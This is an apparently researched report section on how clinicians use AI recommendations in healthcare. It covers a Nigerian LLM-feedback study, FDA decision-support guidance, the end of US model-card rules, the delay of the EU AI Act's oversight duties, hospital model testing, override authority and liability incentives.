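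A study in Nigeria suggests why ratings of notes can make care look better than it is. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), community health workers at two clinics in Kano examined patients, wrote a care plan for each, and revised it after feedback from a language model. A doctor then independently examined and treated each patient, and later rated the health worker's two plans without knowing which was which.

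The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the feedback helped. University doctors who read a sample of the notes also preferred the revised plans. But the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The feedback led health workers to order fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections.

The language model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, and these were about as likely to move testing and prescribing decisions away from the doctor's plan as towards it. The health workers followed about a third of them. They were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plan closer to the doctor's, so leaving the decision to them did little to filter out bad advice.

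The Nigerian health workers had less training than Penda's clinical officers and used a different tool. They also knew that their plans would not affect the patient's treatment, which may have made them less careful. Still, the results are a reason for caution about both Penda studies, because a reviewer who reads only the notes can't see a symptom that the clinician missed or didn't write down. This affects both the 2025 error rates and the 28% of responses to red alerts that reviewers thought were justified. Reviewers would think a clinician was wrong to reject an alert if the reason was something the clinician saw in the patient but didn't record.

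## Rules and hospital oversight for AI recommendations

Penda decided for itself how to test AI Consult, when the software should interrupt clinicians and how hard it should push them to respond. In most hospitals, regulators, software companies and internal committees share these decisions. Their rules depend on assumptions about how people will use AI advice.

| Arrangement | What it expects people to do | Status in early December 2026 |
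|---|---|---|
| US device law | Use their own judgment if they can check the basis of the advice | In force, with guidance revised in January 2026 |
| US disclosure rules for record companies | Read how a model was built and tested, and act on it | In force until 28 December 2026 |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Guard against automation bias once they know about it | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
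| Hospital oversight | Notice a bad model and switch it off | Left largely to each hospital in the US |

### When software escapes FDA review

The 21st Century Cures Act, a US law from 2016, exempts some decision support from regulation as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Software has to meet four conditions:

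- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as diagnoses, single test results or treatment guidelines.
- It gives a health professional recommendations without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

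The FDA uses the fourth condition to address automation bias, including errors of commission and omission. It argues that the bias is worse in urgent situations because people have no time to consider other information. Software meant for urgent decisions therefore fails the condition, no matter how much the developer discloses. An alarm for sepsis or stroke counts as a device, but a warning about two interacting drugs can be exempt. The FDA also doesn't intend to enforce device rules against certain tools that predict a patient's risk of heart problems, unless they predict the risk over the next 24 hours.

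The current version of the guidance, dated 29 January 2026, makes a small correction to the one issued on 6 January. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA has moved its urgency test from the third condition to the fourth since the 2022 version, but its approach is the same and it still hasn't defined "time critical." The developer of an alert for kidney injury, which can worsen over days, would have to guess whether the alert counts as time critical.

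One study that Jackson and colleagues reviewed gives some support to the FDA's view of urgency, since doctors relied on AI more when they had less time. There is weaker evidence that clinicians with enough time will check the advice. The clinicians interviewed about TREWS seldom studied the measurements behind its alerts, and the highlighted X-rays in Jabbour and colleagues' study did little to protect people from a biased model. The FDA says developers may need "in some cases" to test whether clinicians can use the information, so a developer may qualify for the exemption without showing that anyone rejects wrong advice.

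One of the FDA's examples is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. It was trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites and isn't used for urgent decisions. It still counts as a device because its developer doesn't adequately disclose the inputs, the details of the data or the main factors behind each recommendation. If the developer disclosed all of this, the same software could apparently avoid review, even though its advice would be no more accurate.

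The third condition has a similar weakness. The FDA accepts a ranked list of options as support for a clinician's judgment but is warier of a single answer, though it makes allowances when only one option is clinically appropriate. However, lists gave the worst results in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, where radiologists often repeated the AI's wrong first choice. That evidence is weak, but it doesn't support the idea that lists keep people's judgment independent.

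The guidance also does little to address under-reliance. Drug interaction warnings can be exempt because doctors have a chance to check them, but doctors override most of these warnings, sometimes wrongly. Meeting the FDA's four conditions does not make a warning relevant enough to read.

The guidance is not legally binding, and practice doesn't always match it. It classifies sepsis alarms as devices, but Bayesian Health described its April 2026 clearance as the first for a continuous AI sepsis monitor. If that is right, hundreds of hospitals were already using version 2 of Epic's sepsis model without such a clearance.

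The FDA is still working out its policy on language models. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper on generative AI in patient care (Reuter, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*).

### Disclosure rules that end in December 2026

US hospitals rely on federally certified record software to take part in some Medicare programmes, so the government can set conditions for the companies that sell it. Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about the tool, often called a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists these facts, which include who built and funded the tool, which patients it is for, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it.

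HTI-1, the rule that introduced model cards, was meant for the people using the tools. Users had to be able to reach a plain-language description from the software, directly or through a link, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). The law firm Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the aim as helping users decide for themselves whether a tool is fair, valid, effective and safe.

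On 26 October 2026, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health IT (ONC), which runs the certification programme, issued a final rule called HTI-5. From 28 December, the rule removes the model cards and the duty on developers to apply risk management to these tools. ONC dropped many of its other proposals. It had planned to cut 34 of the programme's 60 criteria, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, but cut only 14.

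ONC's main reason was that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients. It also argued that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The EHR Association (2026), the trade group for electronic health record companies, said that several of the certification changes would help developers as well as the hospitals and doctors using their software.

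The first reason is plausible, since a doctor has little time during a shift to read about training data. But most people who commented on the proposal opposed removing the cards, and some said the real readers were the hospital teams that buy software and oversee its safety. Those teams might open a card only once, before signing a contract, so low use at the bedside doesn't show that the cards were useless to them. Nonalgorithmic cites no evidence from either side on whether hospitals with model cards chose better software.

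Hospitals would have needed local testing even with model cards, since version 1 of Epic's sepsis model did much worse at Michigan than in Epic's own tests. But a good card could have prompted useful questions, such as whether to use billing codes to identify sepsis or antibiotic orders as an input.

The two agencies' positions also conflict somewhat. ONC leaves safety to the FDA, but the FDA exempts some software partly because it comes with the kind of information that ONC will no longer require. Developers who want the exemption still have a reason to provide that information. However, the FDA does not review exempt software before hospitals start using it, so hospitals would have to notice any missing information themselves. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 facts into their purchase contracts and ask for them again whenever the model changes. This should be easier for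 a large hospital system than for a small hospital that depends on one supplier.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of the tendency to rely on the system too much, which the Act calls automation bias. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

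These duties cover AI medical devices that need an outside assessment under EU device law, as well as systems for triaging emergency patients. The EU has postponed them through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that the EU already regulates, including medical devices, and so to most hospital alerts. Researchers cannot measure how the duties affect clinicians' behaviour until they take effect.

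Experiments give little reason to expect much from awareness alone. The students in Skitka's and Lyell and colleagues' experiments followed bad advice despite warnings, and many of the doctors in Qazi and colleagues' study did so despite AI training. None of these studies had a comparison group without the warning or training, so awareness may have helped somewhat. But if a hospital meets the awareness duty by adding a slide to its annual training, it probably won't change much.

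The powers to disregard the output and stop the system seem more useful, because they would let a clinician act on a doubt. Regulators could also ask developers for the kind of evidence that Qazi, Ali and colleagues collected when they tested a traffic light on advice with planted errors. A developer would show clinicians the advice with and without the proposed safeguard, and count how often they followed wrong advice and rejected right advice. Both counts would matter because Article 14 mentions only over-reliance, so a design that made people suspicious of all advice might appear to satisfy it.

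### How many hospitals test their models

The accuracy of the Epic model varied so much between sites that a hospital can't safely rely on another hospital's results. A hospital can run a new model in silent mode, choose a threshold that suits its own patients and staff, and try the alert on a few wards. It then has to keep checking the model and give someone the power to turn it off.

*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, mostly from their electronic health record vendor. Of the hospitals that used them, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested for bias. So about a quarter of all the hospitals (39% of 65%) used predictive models without testing their accuracy locally. Hospitals with high operating margins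 and those in larger systems were more likely to run these tests.

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025), a newer government report based on the 2024 round of the survey, found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI. Of those, 82% evaluated it for accuracy, 74% evaluated it for bias, and 79% evaluated it after putting it into use. Only about 13% of all hospitals therefore used predictive AI without evaluating its accuracy. The two reports may have counted evaluations differently, so the real improvement could be smaller.

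Neither survey shows how good the tests were. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 admissions a month, 40 of which involve sepsis, and runs a model in silent mode for one month. If the model flags 24 of the 40, its measured sensitivity is 60%, plus or minus about 15 percentage points. The hospital couldn't tell a model that catches half of its cases from one that catches three-quarters. After nine months, the length of MetroHealth's silent test, the margin would be about 5 points. A small hospital might need years to reach that precision, so small hospitals have good reason to pool their results with similar ones.

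Silent mode also can't show how staff will respond to the alert, and the alert's accuracy becomes harder to measure once staff can see it. If a nurse responds to a correct alert and early treatment prevents sepsis, the alert will appear as a false alarm in the monitoring report. A hospital could avoid this by keeping the alert silent for a random share of patients, as MetroHealth did in its study, but an ethics board would first have to agree that withholding the alert was acceptable.

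With a daily count of alerts, staff at the Shanghai hospital would have noticed the surge in nasal spray warnings within a day or two. A hospital could decide in advance to investigate any alert whose volume doubles, and name the person who can switch it off. Michigan used this power when it paused its sepsis alerts.

Hospitals should also record how often people reverse the software's decisions. One example comes from WISeR, Medicare's trial of AI in approving treatments. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the share rose to 84% after human review. The reviewers therefore reversed more than half of the AI's non-approvals. Disagreement on that scale is a reason to examine the cases, although it doesn't by itself prove that the reviewers were right.

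The surveys are based on hospitals' own reports of what they do, and they don't compare hospitals that test their models with hospitals that don't. The main evidence for local testing is therefore the large differences in accuracy between sites. These differences are a strong reason to test whether a model works at a given hospital, but they don't show how much testing will improve clinicians' decisions.

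### Who may override

Nearly every policy says a human makes the final decision, but staff also need to know which human, and whether that person can make it in practice. The nurse in San Francisco could have refused to give 38½ tablets, but she didn't feel she had permission to stop the process.

*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, describes how nurses experience AI tools at work. It opens with a fictional nurse, a composite of the accounts Wells and Park collected, who spends a week failing to find anyone who can override the software that set her shifts. Wells and Park write that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools with no guidance about who is responsible for errors. The institute is critical of the AI industry, and accounts from focus groups can't show how common these problems are.

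The scheduling software in the report is Timpani, which the hospital chain HCA Healthcare developed with Palantir. Nurses told the researchers that it had assigned them six consecutive shifts, according to El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026). HCA nurses had already complained to Wired, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of its reporting, *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026). One of them, critical care nurse and union leader Amber Retzloff, said she had requested 50 particular shifts over four months and got different ones more than half the time. Some nurses alleged that poor staffing had potentially harmed patients. HCA replied that nursing leaders, not the software, make the final scheduling decisions.

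Both accounts could be accurate. A manager may have the authority to change a schedule but lack the time to reconsider hundreds of shifts, or may not want to depart from the software's plan. The nurse would then find that nobody overrides the plan. Timpani schedules staff and doesn't advise on treatment, so these complaints are not evidence that nurses have to obey clinical alerts. But the same gap between formal and practical authority could arise with a sepsis alert if a nurse has to find a busy doctor before she can dismiss it.

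Performance monitoring, as in the SCREEN trial and at Penda, can add to the pressure to comply. Hospitals can reasonably ask clinicians to acknowledge alerts quickly, but ranking them by compliance makes those who correctly reject bad advice look worse than those who follow everything. Reviewing a sample of both followed and overridden alerts would be fairer.

Many nurses don't know what their employer expects them to do with AI. In a survey covered in *As AI becomes integral to nursing* (Pearson, 2026), only 8% said their organization had spelled this out, and 46% had received no AI training in the past year. In *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (Hagland, 2026), Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, says that nurses had no part in developing or governing some of the tools they are given. He is optimistic about sepsis models,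 but thinks a hospital redesigning emergency triage needs to involve a triage nurse as well as a specialist in nursing software.

Diaz (2026) reports in *The new voice in health system AI decisions* that workers at Kaiser, HCA and Mayo Clinic are helping to shape AI investments and the design of tools. Staff who help choose a tool may be better able to report its faults, but they may also become more willing to follow its recommendations.

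Even clear authority to override AI recommendations is a limited safeguard. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, quoted in *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust*, calls depending on clinicians alone to double-check AI "an unreliable safety strategy." The experiments with wrong advice support this view, since many doctors accepted errors they were free to reject.

### How liability can push clinicians either way

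A clinician who worries about being sued or disciplined may weigh the benefits and drawbacks of responding to an alert differently than the patient would.

Suppose, as in the earlier worked example, that a model produces 24 true alerts and 144 false ones, and that the clinician has no way to check them. If treating an ill patient does three times as much good as a needless response does harm, patients are better off if the clinician ignores the alerts. But suppose the clinician expects ten times as much blame for ignoring a true alert as for following a false one. Ignoring every alert would then bring 240 units of blame and following every alert only 144, so following them is safer for the clinician. Blame could easily be this uneven when the response is a blood test, because few patients sue over an unnecessary test, while an ignored alert leaves a timestamped record.

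Fear of blame can also lead clinicians to ignore alerts that would help patients. Suppose treatment does ten times as much good as a needless response does harm, so that patients would benefit if the clinician followed every alert. If the treatment is unusual and has visible side effects, the clinician may expect only three times as much blame for ignoring a true alert as for treating someone needlessly. Ignoring every alert is then safer for the clinician. Ignoring a true alert may bring little blame relative to the harm because the patient may never learn that software recommended a drug, whereas a patient injured by a drug knows who prescribed it.

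To test how potential jurors might judge doctors who use AI, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults about a doctor whose patient came to harm after the doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, they report that when the AI recommended standard care, people judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice gave the doctor no similar protection. This suggests that fear of juries gives doctors a reason to follow standard advice, even for a patient who is an exception. The evidence that it gives them a reason to reject unusual advice is weaker. Real jurors would also hear from lawyers and expert witnesses, who might change their minds.

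To qualify for the FDA's exemption, software must be intended to leave clinicians relying primarily on their own judgment. If a doctor follows its wrong advice, the developer can try to avoid liability by arguing that the doctor should have caught the mistake. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing hospitals and doctors want the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. The groups argue that the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools.

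Making developers legally responsible would give them a stronger reason to test their products, but it could also produce more alerts. A company that can be sued for failing to warn, but not for warning too often, will tend to set a low threshold for alerts and leave the hospital to deal with the false alarms.

A hospital can't change liability law, but it can decide how it treats its own staff. It could promise to judge clinicians by what they knew at the time, whether they overrode an alert or followed one that turned out to be wrong. Asking for a short reason when a clinician rejects a high-risk alert would help with later reviews. But if the hospital asks every time, the reasons may become as unreliable as many of those clinicians give for overriding drug warnings.
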